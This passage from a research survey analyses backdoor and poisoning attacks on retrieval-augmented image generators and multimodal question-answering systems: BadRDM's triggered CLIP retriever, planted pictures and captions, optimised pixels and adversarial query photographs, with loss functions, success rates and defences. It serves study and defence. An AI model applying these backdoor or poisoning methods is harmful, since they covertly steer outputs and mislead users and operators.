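BadRDM has two versions, which differ in what the attacker wants to appear. In class-conditional generation, every prompt follows a template such as "An image of a [class]", and the attacker wants pictures of one class, say pelicans, whatever class the user asks for. The database in this test was the training set of ImageNet, which already contains many pictures of each class. The attacker runs a classifier (DenseNet-121) on the pictures of the target class and computes the entropy of its predictions:

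$$H(v)=-\sum_{c}p_c(v)\log p_c(v)$$

where $p_c(v)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$. A picture rated 99% pelican and 1% stork has an entropy of 0.06, while one rated 60% pelican and 40% stork has an entropy of 0.67. The attacker keeps the four pictures with the lowest entropy, which are the most typical examples by the classifier's standard.

The attack produced the target class for 90.9% of triggered prompts with the lowest-entropy pictures, compared with 84.8% for a random batch from the class and 75.6% when $e_{\text{tar}}$ was the mean of the whole class. The whole-class mean includes cluttered and atypical photographs, which probably make it a vaguer target. However, these success rates come from another ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, so some of the gain may come from pictures that are easy for classifiers, and a human judge might see a smaller difference.

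In text-to-image generation, the attacker wants images that fit a whole sentence, such as "A tiger in the forest." The attacker gives this sentence to an ordinary generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, and adds four of the resulting pictures to the database. The success rate was 96.4% with the four generated pictures as the target, compared with 82.8% with a single picture that already matched the sentence. Pictures of the same scene differ in background and composition, so their mean presumably keeps what they have in common.

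The text-to-image database held 20 million crops from OpenImages, a public photo collection, so four inserted pictures made up one in every 5 million. The attack also worked with fewer, succeeding 89.6% of the time with one inserted picture, 91.2% with two and 96.9% with three.

### Success rates and clean image quality

The tests attacked the generator of Blattmann and colleagues, which receives the embeddings of the prompt and of the four nearest pictures. Fang and colleagues tried ten target classes and ten target sentences. For the sentences, they added the trigger to MS-COCO prompts and used a vision-language model (Qwen2-VL) to check whether each output matched the attacker's sentence. Without an attack, the model almost never found a match, so it was not simply labelling every output a match.

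No earlier attack on retrieval-augmented diffusion models existed, so the paper adapts three attacks on encoders for comparison. PoiMM plants mismatched pairs in an encoder's training data, and BadCM is the backdoor for older cross-modal retrievers described in the previous section. The paper labels the third "BadT2I" but cites *Rickrolling the Artist*, whose attack retrains a CLIP text encoder. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026) lists BadT2I and the Rickrolling attack separately and describes BadT2I as retraining the diffusion model itself.

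| | Clean retriever | PoiMM | "BadT2I" | BadCM | BadRDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, class-conditional | 0.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% | 54.1% | 90.9% |
| Success, text-to-image | 0.5% | 67.4% | 51.9% | 68.9% | 96.4% |
| FID on clean prompts, class-conditional | 20.75 | 19.52 | 21.73 | 19.27 | 19.13 |
| FID on clean prompts, text-to-image | 22.09 | 20.44 | 18.92 | 24.20 | 21.59 |

BadRDM beats the best of the other methods by 27 to 29 points. PoiMM and BadCM were designed for attackers who can only slip examples into someone else's training data. Much of their design goes into hiding those examples, which doesn't help a supplier who trains the encoder directly. The comparison therefore shows that a purpose-built loss works better than adapted methods, but it doesn't show how far BadRDM would beat another attack built for the same purpose. In a later comparison with a smaller database, *Red-teaming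 Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* reports a text-to-image success rate of only 38% to 40% for BadRDM.

On prompts without the trigger, the backdoored system produced slightly better images than the clean one, with a lower FID in both tasks. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the benign loss, which further trains the encoder to match captions to pictures. That seems right, but it means the clean system is the wrong baseline for measuring how much the backdoor harms image quality. A fairer one would be an encoder with the same extra training and no poisoning loss. When they removed the benign loss, the attack worked equally well (96.7%), but FID rose to 22.46, slightly worse than the clean system's.

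Small differences between these scores mean little because Fang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The average CLIP similarity between clean prompts and their images was 0.297 for the clean system. For BadRDM, the main results give 0.304, but the test of the benign loss gives 0.294 for what should be the same configuration. Depending on which figure is right, the backdoor slightly improved or slightly worsened the match, but neither change would alert a user.

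The paper also measures the CLIP similarity between the output and the attacker's target. For class-conditional attacks, this similarity is 0.674, about twice the 0.336 between images from clean prompts and the prompts themselves. The two figures probably come from different kinds of comparison, so the classifier's success rate is a safer guide.

The attack also worked on other CLIP-style retrievers. Class-conditional success was 91.0% with ALIGN, 91.5% with SigLIP and 91.9% with EVA-CLIP. One encoder can also hold many backdoors, and text-to-image success stayed above 95% with 1 to 16 triggers.

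### How much the planted pictures matter

A hub takes up one place among the retrieved pictures, so its influence shrinks as $k$ grows. BadRDM avoids this limitation because it moves the query into the target region, where other stored pictures show similar content. Fang and colleagues varied $k$ from 1 to 32 and found the attack effective across that range. At $k=32$, the four planted pictures can fill at most an eighth of the places, so most of the pictures the generator received must have come from the ordinary database.

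The retrieval measurements are consistent with this. The backdoor raised the average similarity between triggered prompts and planted pictures by 0.55, a large increase given that true pairs score around 0.3. It also raised the planted pictures' share of all retrieved pictures by 87.5 percentage points. Most retrieval success rates are shares of queries, so they aren't directly comparable with this figure. The remaining retrieved pictures also tended to match the target.

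Pairing the backdoored retriever with a clean database lowered the attack's success rate only from 96.4% to 81.2%. The planted pictures, which the paper presents as the first step of the attack, therefore account for about 15 percentage points of its success. The generation success rate when retrieval fails, $g_{\text{miss}}$, is about 0.81 in this test, although it is normally close to zero.

Fang and colleagues attribute the 81.2% to the encoder finding suitable pictures already in the clean database. This is plausible, because the targets were everyday scenes such as "A house on the lake", and 20 million photographs are bound to include some. But the backdoor may also affect the generator directly, because in the system they describe, the backdoored encoder also supplies the generator with the prompt's embedding. If that embedding lies among those of tiger pictures, the generator may draw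 a tiger whatever the search returns.

A variant of the generator that receives only retrieved pictures helps to separate their effect from that of the prompt's embedding. With the poisoned database, the attack succeeded on 90.2% of class-conditional prompts and 95.5% of text-to-image prompts, almost as often as before, so the retrieved pictures are enough by themselves. Running the same variant with a clean database would have shown how much the prompt's embedding contributes without the planted pictures, but the paper reports the clean-database result only as a single figure.

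An attacker who wants images of tigers may not need to change the database at all, but one who wants a particular product or logo would probably still have to plant pictures of it, because an ordinary database is unlikely to contain any. None of the 20 targets tests this.

### Defences

Fang and colleagues tested five defences against the text-to-image attack. Three try to clean the retriever. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on clean pairs, CleanCLIP is a fine-tuning method designed for poisoned encoders of this type, and backdoor unlearning tries to erase the association with the trigger. The other two work on prompts. TextPerturb alters the wording to try to break the trigger, while UFID makes several altered versions of a prompt, compares the images they produce, and blocks prompts that look suspicious. CLIP-FID, in the last column, is FID computed on CLIP's features.

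| Defence | Attack success | FID | CLIP-FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 21.59 | 3.72 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 18.72 | 5.67 |
| CleanCLIP | 90.3% | 19.16 | 5.90 |
| Backdoor unlearning | 90.2% | 22.55 | 4.37 |
| UFID | 40.5% | 21.59 | 3.72 |
| TextPerturb | 96.3% | 26.28 | 7.93 |

Clean captions almost never contain the trigger, so clean fine-tuning does not directly train the encoder to handle triggered prompts differently. Any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect of other weight changes. Fang and colleagues also say that fine-tuning harms normal quality, but in their results FID improved while CLIP-FID got worse.

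UFID worked best, and it suits the attack's weakness that a triggered prompt, unlike an ordinary one, leads to the same scene even when the rest of its wording changes. But UFID's unchanged quality scores may be misleading. It doesn't modify the generator, so FID can't change, and the table has no column for harmless prompts that UFID blocks by mistake. UFID also has to generate several images to check one request.

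They also used two standard detectors to look for signs of triggered prompts in the retriever's internal activations. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean prompts, activation clustering catches 16.4% of triggered prompts, and an isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, catches 21.3%.

Because the backdoor raises similarity so sharply, an operator could flag any prompt whose best match scores far above the usual range. This simpler check might work better, but the paper doesn't test it, and an attacker who expected it could train the backdoor to raise similarity less.

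Searching the database for planted pictures is much less promising. Fang and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model to screen stored pictures for harmful content. They expect high accuracy but report no test. Such a filter would miss a planted picture of a house by a lake, because the picture is harmless. There may also be no pictures to screen, since this kind of generator needs only embeddings and the supplier may publish nothing else.

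For a database of embeddings alone, they ranked every item by its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, expecting planted items to be unusually isolated. The four planted pictures ranked between about 12,000th and 13 millionth, too low for anyone to find them. However, these figures look unreliable. The 24 entries, covering four pictures and six values of $k$, contain only seven different ranks, repeated to five digits for different pictures and different $k$. Real measurements would be very unlikely to coincide like that. The conclusion may still be correct, since a generated picture of a common scene has no obvious reason to be isolated, and a clean database has no planted items to find.

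### Who would install the retriever?

The attack fails if the operator uses a clean retriever, because an encoder that was not trained on the trigger has not learned to associate it with the planted pictures. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this for a poisoned database paired with an open-source encoder. The attack therefore depends on someone installing an encoder from an unverified supplier.

Fang and colleagues argue that people with small budgets will download a database together with its retriever because they can't afford to build their own. The argument is stronger for the database than for the retriever, because encoding 20 million pictures takes effort, while the official CLIP weights are free. Blattmann and colleagues used those weights unmodified, and ImageAuditor assumes that deployed systems overwhelmingly use off-the-shelf CLIP variants. If so, few operators would be exposed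 to BadRDM. The most likely victims are in specialised fields such as medical imaging or fashion, where a retriever tuned to the subject has advantages and buyers would expect its weights to differ from CLIP's.

They also defend the threat model as standard in research on retrieval-augmented generation, citing four earlier attacks on language models. At least one of these, *Phantom* (2024), assumes a much weaker attacker, who plants a poisoned document in the database and leaves the retriever alone. Malicious retrievers do have a parallel in code generation, where Li, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) backdoored a retriever that supplies code examples to language models. It ranked vulnerable code among its top five results in 51.29% of cases, and models such as GPT-4o then wrote vulnerable code in over 40% of the targeted scenarios. A flaw in working code is also much easier to overlook than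 a picture of the wrong subject.

### Comparing the encoder with a trusted copy

Fang and colleagues say that comparing the retriever with a clean CLIP model is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the operator knows neither the trigger nor the target pictures, and the two encoders behave alike on ordinary prompts. This is a fair objection to an audit that runs ordinary test prompts before deployment, but an operator with a trusted copy of the model has other options.

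If the supplier claims to be distributing the official CLIP weights, comparing the files will expose any change. If the supplier admits to fine-tuning, the weights will differ anyway, so the operator has to compare behaviour. One way is to run every real prompt through both the official encoder and the supplied one and check whether they retrieve similar pictures. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, because the user's prompt supplies it. When a triggered prompt arrives, the clean encoder retrieves pictures that fit the request, while the backdoored one retrieves pictures that fit the attacker's target. The check adds one text encoding and one search per prompt, which together take far less computation than generating an image.

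An even simpler option is to use the trusted encoder alone. BadRDM leaves the image encoder unchanged, so if the supplier started from official CLIP, the published embeddings are the ones that official CLIP would produce. The operator can search them with CLIP's original text encoder, without needing the pictures. This would remove the backdoor with a small loss of quality, raising the FID in the text-to-image test from 21.59 to 22.09. A supplier could try to prevent this by changing the image encoder as well, but the victim's generator was trained to work with ordinary CLIP embeddings, so large changes would probably spoil its output.

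Comparing an encoder with a trusted copy might also reveal poisoning without the trigger, if the poisoning made the encoder worse at subjects outside the data used for it. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports this for TrojanRAG, a backdoor for text retrievers. Training on one set of questions improved normal retrieval on that set but substantially degraded it on two others, so the poisoned retriever could be distinguished from a clean one. Fang and colleagues measured clean performance only on common photographic subjects, so the same test might work on BadRDM. But legitimate fine-tuning can cause the same kind of loss, so a poor result would be grounds for suspicion, not proof of poisoning.

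### Who would type the trigger?

The main experiments use short strings as triggers that nobody would type by accident. The paper gives the trigger as "ab." in one place and as "cf." and "gg.", each repeated twice, in another. The attacker therefore needs a way to get the trigger into other people's prompts, for example through a shared prompt template or a tool that rewrites requests. An attacker gains little by typing it into their own prompt, since they could ask for the picture they want.

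Fang and colleagues therefore also tested natural phrases. The attack success rate was 97.8% with "Van Gogh style" and "Monet style" as triggers, and 98.4% with "I love" and "We like", with no loss of quality on other prompts. Users would set off these backdoors without knowing it. Attacks on text retrieval have also relied on users triggering them unknowingly. Names such as "LeBron James" trigger *Phantom*. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), planted passages reached the top five for 52.22% of triggered queries on one dataset, although they made up only 0.048% of the collection.

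A common trigger reaches more people but also exposes the attack sooner, because each activation produces an image unrelated to the request. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the phrase, the chance that the backdoor is never activated is about 37% over the first 1,000 prompts and below 1% over the first 5,000. A rare phrase that only the intended victims use, such as the name of a competitor's product, would keep the attack hidden longer. Fang and colleagues did not test such triggers, or measure how often a phrase close to the trigger, such as "I really love", activates the backdoor by mistake.

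## Poisoning systems that answer questions from retrieved images, 2025–2026

A backdoored retriever works only if someone installs it. Most other attacks on image-based RAG leave the retriever unchanged and alter the stored items or the query. Most of them also target systems that return text. A user asks a question, the retriever fetches images, usually with captions, and a vision-language model uses them to write an answer. Text answers are easier to score than generated images because a program can check whether an answer contains the attacker's words.

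### Planting a picture together with its caption

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems where the user types a question and submits no picture. The main retriever, CLIP, compares the question with the stored pictures and ignores their captions. In some tests, a vision-language model then rates the top five candidates, with or without their captions, and the system keeps those rated most likely to be relevant.

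The query-specific attack targets one question whose answer the attacker knows. Suppose the question is what colour dress the singer Jennie wore to the 2023 Met Gala, and the answer is black. The attacker asks a GPT-4 model for a wrong answer, such as white, and a matching caption, then uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the caption. None of this requires access to the target system. An attacker with white-box access to the retriever can also adjust the pixels over 50 steps to move the image's embedding closer to the question's, as in an adversarial illusion.

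Ha and colleagues took questions from two benchmarks, MultimodalQA (MMQA) and WebQA, and kept only those that two vision-language models got wrong without retrieval. This left 125 questions from MMQA and 1,261 from WebQA. They built each database from the pictures that accompany the benchmark's questions, one per question in MMQA and often two in WebQA. This implies a few hundred pictures for MMQA and a few thousand for WebQA, so a planted picture competed with far fewer others than in the BadRDM experiments.

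CLIP retrieved one picture for each MMQA question, and LLaVA wrote the answer. The attacker's unoptimised picture ranked first for 36.0% of questions, and LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to 22.4%. Optimising the picture raised these rates to 88.8% and 56.8%, and correct answers fell from 59.2% to 11.2%.

LLaVA sometimes gives the attacker's wrong answer by coincidence. In a control test where the retriever never returned the planted entry, this happened for 4.8% of questions. With that rate as $g_{\text{miss}}$, the earlier formula for generation success gives

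$$g_{\text{hit}}=\frac{0.568-(1-0.888)\times 0.048}{0.888}\approx 0.63$$

so LLaVA repeated the attacker's answer about 63% of the time when it received the planted entry.

Re-sorting the candidates helped the attacker who had no access to the retriever. The planted picture then only had to reach the top five, where a caption written for the question could lead the re-sorting model to rank it first. When that model was given captions, the unoptimised entry ranked first for 55.2% of questions, up from 36.0%. The optimised entry fell from 88.8% to 74.4%, probably because pixel changes tuned to CLIP don't affect a different model in the same way.

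On WebQA, where the system passes two pictures to LLaVA, the retriever returned the optimised picture for 99.8% of questions, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0%. Ha and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the second picture may be genuine and let the model recover. Their figures don't support this well, because the retriever found only 10.9% of the true pictures, or about one for every five questions, so the planted picture rarely had a genuine one beside it. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA answered only 26.0% of WebQA questions correctly even before the attack, so 23.0% may be close to the highest rate possible with any evidence.

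The global attack is meant to spoil every answer at once. The attacker starts with random noise and optimises it to match the average of all the questions, which makes the resulting picture a hub. In one version, an attacker with access only to the retriever plants five such pictures, with a caption claiming that they are always relevant. On MMQA, the share of true pictures retrieved fell from 83.2% to 1.6%, and accuracy fell to 8.8%. However, Ha and colleagues optimised the pictures on the same questions they used for testing. The hub experiments described earlier are better evidence that such an attack works on queries the attacker hasn't seen. A picture made from noise would also look odd to anyone who opened it.

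An attacker with white-box access to the retriever, the reranking model and the answering model can make the system reply "sorry" by planting one picture. The 0% accuracy reported in the paper's abstract comes from one of 12 configurations, a WebQA test with Qwen-VL-Chat. On MMQA, accuracy after the attack ranged from 1.6% to 23.2%. The attack almost failed on MMQA when LLaVA reranked the candidates and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers, lowering accuracy only from 49.6% to 47.2%, or from 51.2% to 46.4% when LLaVA was also given the captions.

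The query-specific pictures transferred better. Those optimised against CLIP also displaced the true pictures when the system used OpenCLIP or SigLIP, and recall fell by up to 56 percentage points. Ha and colleagues tried several defences. Rewording the question before the search made little difference, and a filter that compares each picture with its caption caught none of the planted entries. A detector that looks for strange text or altered pixels flagged 10.4% of the unoptimised entries and 7.2% of the optimised ones, but only 3.2% to 4.0% of the global ones. Because its threshold also flags 5% of clean entries, it was no better than chance against the global attack.

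### When the question comes with a photograph

The user may also submit a photograph and ask, for example, "Which building is this?" In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked systems of this type with much larger databases, containing 481,782 image–text pairs from InfoSeek and 335,135 from OVEN. Their retriever, CLIP-SF, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to search with pictures and text together. It compares the combined embedding of the photograph and question with the combined embedding of each stored pair. The attacker plants five pairs for each of 50 target questions per database, and the system retrieves three pairs per question.

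The planted text starts with a copy of the user's question, which helps the text rank higher in retrieval, followed by a description that leads to the wrong answer. For a photograph of the White House, the attacker might want the answer "Buckingham Palace". GPT-4o writes the description, then answers the question using the description as evidence. If its answer isn't the one the attacker wants, GPT-4o revises the description and tries again. Most descriptions work the first time.

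The attacker can choose the picture in two ways. The dirty-label attack uses the user's own photograph, so a photograph of the White House might appear above a text about Buckingham Palace. This requires no access to the retriever, but a moderator could spot the mismatch. In the clean-label attack, DALL·E 3 draws a picture that fits the false description. An attacker with white-box access to the retriever then changes its pixels by up to 32 steps out of 255, until the embedding of the picture and text together is close to that of the user's query. A person comparing the altered picture with its text would see nothing wrong.

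Both attacks worked well in these large databases. On InfoSeek, dirty-label pairs filled all three retrieved places, and the eight models gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average. Clean-label pairs filled 97% of the places and produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time. On OVEN, the models gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time with dirty-label pairs and 86% with clean-label pairs. The eight models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now about two years old, and newer models may treat contradictory evidence differently.

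Because the retriever combines picture and text, the clean-label attack depended on both the copied question and the pixel changes. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on InfoSeek, the full attack succeeded on 94% of questions, compared with 32% without the copied question and 28% without the pixel changes. It still succeeded on 74% when the pixel changes were limited to 8 steps.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the attacker knows the photograph in advance. This is reasonable for a product picture that many people copy from the same shop, but not for a tourist's own snapshot of the White House. Liu and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the photograph the same, and the dirty-label attack still succeeded 95% of the time on both databases. An attacker who has only a different photograph of the same building might do much worse.

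One defence deletes duplicate pictures. It reduced the five dirty-label copies to one, which lowered the attack's success from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek but only from 96% to 78% on OVEN. The defence compares SHA-256 hashes, which change with any edit to a file, so an attacker could get around it by changing one pixel in each copy. Another defence used a diffusion model to clean every picture in OVEN. This cut clean-label success by 66 percentage points, but dirty-label success by only 4, since a dirty-label picture has no altered pixels to clean. The cleaning took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics cards and lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack.

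Liu and colleagues also tested changes to how the system searches. Searching with the photograph alone lowered clean-label success from 95% to 60% in a smaller test, and searching with the question alone lowered dirty-label success from 100% to 40%. But accuracy without an attack fell from 95% to 35% with the photograph alone and to 15% with the question alone, too low for practical use. Retrieving more pairs than the attacker had planted reduced accuracy less and sharply lowered clean-label success, although dirty-label success stayed above 80%. An attacker could respond by planting more pairs. With ten per question, planted pairs again filled nearly all the retrieved places in both attacks.

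Other attacks target medical systems that retrieve images, including *Medusa* (2025) and M3Att.

### Changing only the picture

In visual document retrieval, the stored items are screenshots of PDF pages, so any text is part of the picture and there may be no caption to alter. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, planted a single page in a collection of 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and in another of 1,538 pages of company reports. They started from a page unrelated to any of the questions and changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. With white-box access to both the retriever and the answering model, they minimised

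$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_R\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_G\mathcal{L}_G$$

where the retrieval loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S(q,I')-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S(q,I')$$

Here $I'$ is the planted page, $S$ is the retriever's similarity score, $Q^+$ is the set of targeted questions and $Q^-$ is the set of all other questions. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_R$ raises the page's similarity to the targeted questions and lowers its similarity to the rest. The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ measures how far the model's answers are from the ones the attacker wants. For questions in $Q^-$, the attacker wants the correct answers. If the attack targets every question, $Q^-$ is empty.

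Shereen and colleagues compared CLIP-L, the ordinary large CLIP model, with ColPali and GME, two newer retrievers trained to find document pages. The table gives results for the collection about artificial intelligence, and the ranges cover three answering models.

| | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct page first, no attack | 21% | 67% | 58% |
| Planted page first, one target question | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
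| Planted page first, five related questions | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| Planted page first, every question | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted page in top five, every question | 99–100% | 5–6% | 13–19% |

Each figure for attacks on a single target question comes from only five runs, so 60% means three successes. The contrast is much clearer for attacks on every question, and Shereen and colleagues measured it on questions they had not used for the optimisation.

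Part of ColPali's resistance may come from its scoring rule. CLIP-L gives each page one embedding, while ColPali gives separate embeddings to the tokens of the question, $q_i$, and to the regions of the page, $d_j$:

$$S(q,I)=\sum_i\max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

The score uses each question token's best match on the page, so a page would need a good match for every token in every question to rank first for all of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the universal page never ranked first on GME either, and GME compares single embeddings, as CLIP-L does.

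Shereen and colleagues suggest that the modality gap is responsible. In two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, questions and pages form separate groups for CLIP-L but lie much closer together for ColPali and GME. The gap gives a hub its advantage with CLIP-L. With little or no gap, the genuine pages are already near their questions, and one planted page can't be near every question. Such maps distort distances, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the results without an attack fit the explanation. CLIP-L ranks the correct page first for only 21% of questions, so the planted page has weak competition.

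Making the model produce the attacker's answer was usually easier than making the retriever return the malicious page. When Shereen and colleagues gave GME's universal page directly to the answering models, all three repeated the attacker's sentence, "I will not reply to you!", almost word for word. But GME never ranked that page first, so the attack would have failed in a system that retrieves only one page.

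Without white-box access, pages optimised on other models never appeared in the top five. Asking a commercial image generator for a misleading page worked better. Pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in 60% to 100% of tests on single questions. Pages from GPT-5 ranked first in only 20% to 40%, but they moved the system's answers closer to those the attacker wanted. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to readable text in the pictures, which a person would also notice. None of these pages worked as a universal attack.

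They also tested defences against the white-box attack. Retrieving five pages instead of one made the attack ineffective if the attacker had prepared for only one. When the attacker included other pages in the optimisation, the attack recovered about half its effect with CLIP-L and almost none with the newer retrievers.

Another defence uses a vision-language model to judge whether the retrieved page and the answer are relevant. Two of the three models tested as judges rejected nearly all the attacks. Optimising the page against a particular judge usually got it past that judge, but not past the others. Shereen and colleagues conclude that judges don't make these systems more robust. That seems too pessimistic, because a judge unknown to the attacker still worked in their tests.

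*Vis-Poison* (2026) edits a local detail of a picture that is already relevant to the question. Such a picture should rank well without optimised pixels, so the attacker needs to know less about the retriever and can focus on the detail that determines the answer.

### Changing only the caption

Some platforms control their pictures but let many people edit the captions and tags. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, designed an attack for this situation, called MM-MEPA. A language model receives a description of the picture, the user's question and the correct answer, and writes several captions that each state a plausible wrong answer. For a question about the earrings of the singer P. Susheela, for example, the caption might claim that she is wearing studs. With $e_q$ for the question's embedding, $e_{\text{img}}$ for the picture's and $g$ for the text encoder, the attacker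 chooses the caption

$$t^*=\arg\max_t\;\mathrm{sim}(e_q,g(t))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{sim}(e_{\text{img}},g(t))\ge\tau$$

This picks the caption closest to the question among those that still fit the picture. The caption must fit the picture to get past filters that compare the two. This seems to work, since the similarity scores of false and genuine captions largely overlapped.

Edemacu and Shokri call the attack black-box, but choosing a caption this way requires an encoder. The attack is black-box only if the attacker uses a substitute for the system's own encoder, and Edemacu and Shokri don't say which encoder they used.

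The paper tests the attack on four retrievers and two answering models, using 230 MMQA questions and 2,511 WebQA questions, with one planted caption per question. It doesn't give the size of the database. The highest success rates were 91.6% on MMQA and 66.7% on WebQA. The MMQA figure comes from SigLIP, which found the correct picture for only 15.2% of questions even without an attack, so few operators would choose it for this task. On MMQA, CLIP returned the planted caption for 40.4% of questions, and the attack's success rate was 50.0% with BLIP-2 as the answering model and 40.1% with LLaVA. On WebQA, CLIP returned the planted caption for 89.1% of questions, and the success rates were 64.5% with BLIP-2 and 52.4% with LLaVA.

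These rates probably overstate the attack's effect. An answer counts as a success if it appears anywhere in the planted caption, whether or not the model saw that caption. With SigLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, the attack's success rate was 25.4%, although the retriever returned the planted caption for only 11.4% of questions. Some successes must therefore be coincidences, and the paper doesn't report how often such matches occur without an attack. The drop in accuracy is a more reliable measure. With CLIP and BLIP-2, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 31.3% on MMQA and from 36.0% to 5.8% on WebQA.

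### Does poisoning only the text work?

Ha and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about attacks on text. They attached false captions to four kinds of picture and found that none of the four led LLaVA to give the attacker's answer. The table shows their MMQA results with one retrieved picture and includes the full attack for comparison.

| Picture with the false caption | Planted entry retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
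|---|---|---|---|
| The true picture | 43.2% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| A blank picture | 0.0% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| The true picture with random noise | 0.0% | 5.6% | 58.4% |
| An unrelated photograph | 0.0% | 5.6% | 58.4% |
| An optimised picture (full attack) | 88.8% | 56.8% | 11.2% |

(The results for the noisy picture and the unrelated photograph are identical in every test that the paper reports, so one set may be a copying error.)

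The retrievers' scoring rules explain much of the disagreement. Ha and colleagues' retriever scores only the picture, so a caption can't improve an entry's rank. Edemacu and Shokri define the score as a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{score}=\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(e_q,e_{\text{img}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(e_q,e_{\text{cap}})$$

where $e_{\text{cap}}$ is the caption's embedding. Suppose that the true picture scores 0.30 against the question, its real caption scores 0.60, and a false caption written for the question scores 0.80. (These values are invented.) With $\alpha=0.5$, the genuine entry scores 0.45 and the planted one 0.55, so the false caption wins. With $\alpha=1$, which is Ha and colleagues' rule, both entries score 0.30 and tie. Their results for the true picture look like such a tie, with the planted entry coming first for 43.2% of questions and the genuine one for 48.0%.

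The modality gap makes the caption more influential than $\alpha$ suggests. Two texts on the same subject usually have a much higher similarity than a text and a picture, so differences between captions can outweigh differences between pictures even when the weights are equal.

Edemacu and Shokri never state the value of $\alpha$, but captions must have affected the ranking. With SigLIP on MMQA, the planted entry ranked first for 86.5% of questions and the genuine one for only 1.3%, even though both had the same picture.

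However, the scoring rule explains only retrieval. In Ha and colleagues' test with the true picture, the false caption reached the top for 43.2% of questions, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer only 4.8% of the time, the same rate as when the retriever never returned the false caption. Either LLaVA didn't receive the captions in this test, or it relied on the picture over the text. Ha and colleagues say the model answers from pictures and captions together, which favours the second explanation. Many of the questions concern something visible, such as the colour of a dress, so a model can use the picture to reject a false caption.

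Edemacu and Shokri do give the captions to their answering models, which often repeated them. LLaVA repeated them less often than BLIP-2 with every retriever on both benchmarks, so the choice of model matters. LLaVA's results still differ widely between the two papers, though. Differences in the LLaVA versions, the prompts and how each paper counts success may all contribute.

Poisoning only the text can therefore work when the retriever scores captions and the answering model relies on them. Even then, the text may not be enough if the user's query includes a photograph. In the Poisoned-MRAG experiments, text that copied the user's question filled only 31% of the retrieved places when the accompanying picture was not optimised. A direct test would vary only $\alpha$ and the model's access to captions within one system.

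### Changing only the user's photograph

*HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes the retriever return irrelevant material by faintly altering the photograph that accompanies a question, without changing the database. The retriever adds the photograph's embedding to the question's and looks for the stored items nearest to the sum.

With white-box access to the retriever, the attacker finds the picture in the database that is least similar to the user's photograph and optimises the changes in two stages. The first moves the query away from a caption of the user's photograph and towards a caption of the dissimilar picture. The second continues from there, moving the query away from the user's question and towards a text passage about the dissimilar picture. Both stages use a loss of the form

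$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(|s_{\text{own}}-\beta s_{\text{ref}}|+\gamma,\;0\big)$$

where $s_{\text{own}}$ is the query's similarity to its own text, $s_{\text{ref}}$ its similarity to the reference text, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Luo and colleagues say that minimising this lowers $s_{\text{own}}$ and raises $s_{\text{ref}}$. As printed, though, the absolute value makes the loss smallest when $s_{\text{own}}=\beta s_{\text{ref}}$, so the optimisation would balance the two similarities and stop there. The formula may contain a misprint.

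In the main test, the system answered 5,046 questions from OK-VQA by searching 169,306 text passages and giving the top five to BLIP-2. With a CLIP retriever fine-tuned for the task, the attack cut recall from 74.6% to 31.8% and the answer score from 41.3 to 28.8. With ordinary CLIP, it cut recall from 50.6% to 14.0% and the answer score from 38.5 to 28.4. An existing attack lowered ordinary CLIP's recall slightly further, to 12.8%, so the new method's advantage in retrieval appears only with the fine-tuned retriever. The attack makes answers worse, but the attacker doesn't choose what the system says instead.

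HV-Attack also assumes that the retriever and the answering model can receive differently altered copies of the photograph, but a user uploads a single file. The attacker would have to intercept the photograph inside the system, and someone with that much access could do more damage by simpler means. A realistic version would need one set of changes that works on both components, and a victim who uploads a picture that someone else has altered, such as one copied from a website.

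### From steering answers to steering pictures

The retrieval part of these attacks can carry over to image generators. A generator that searches pictures by the CLIP embedding of a text prompt ranks them the same way as Ha and colleagues' retriever, so a picture optimised for a known question should work as well for a known prompt. The main uncertainty is database size, because a collection of millions is more likely than one of a few hundred to contain a genuine picture that closely matches the prompt. Attacks on captions matter less because most of the generators described earlier don't use captions when they search, though Re-Imagen does.

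Shereen and colleagues' results suggest that switching to a newer retriever could protect image generators against hubs. But ColPali and GME were trained to find document pages, and nobody knows whether encoders trained to find ordinary photographs for short prompts would be equally resistant. Generators that take CLIP embeddings as input would also need either retraining or a separate CLIP encoder to process the retrieved pictures.

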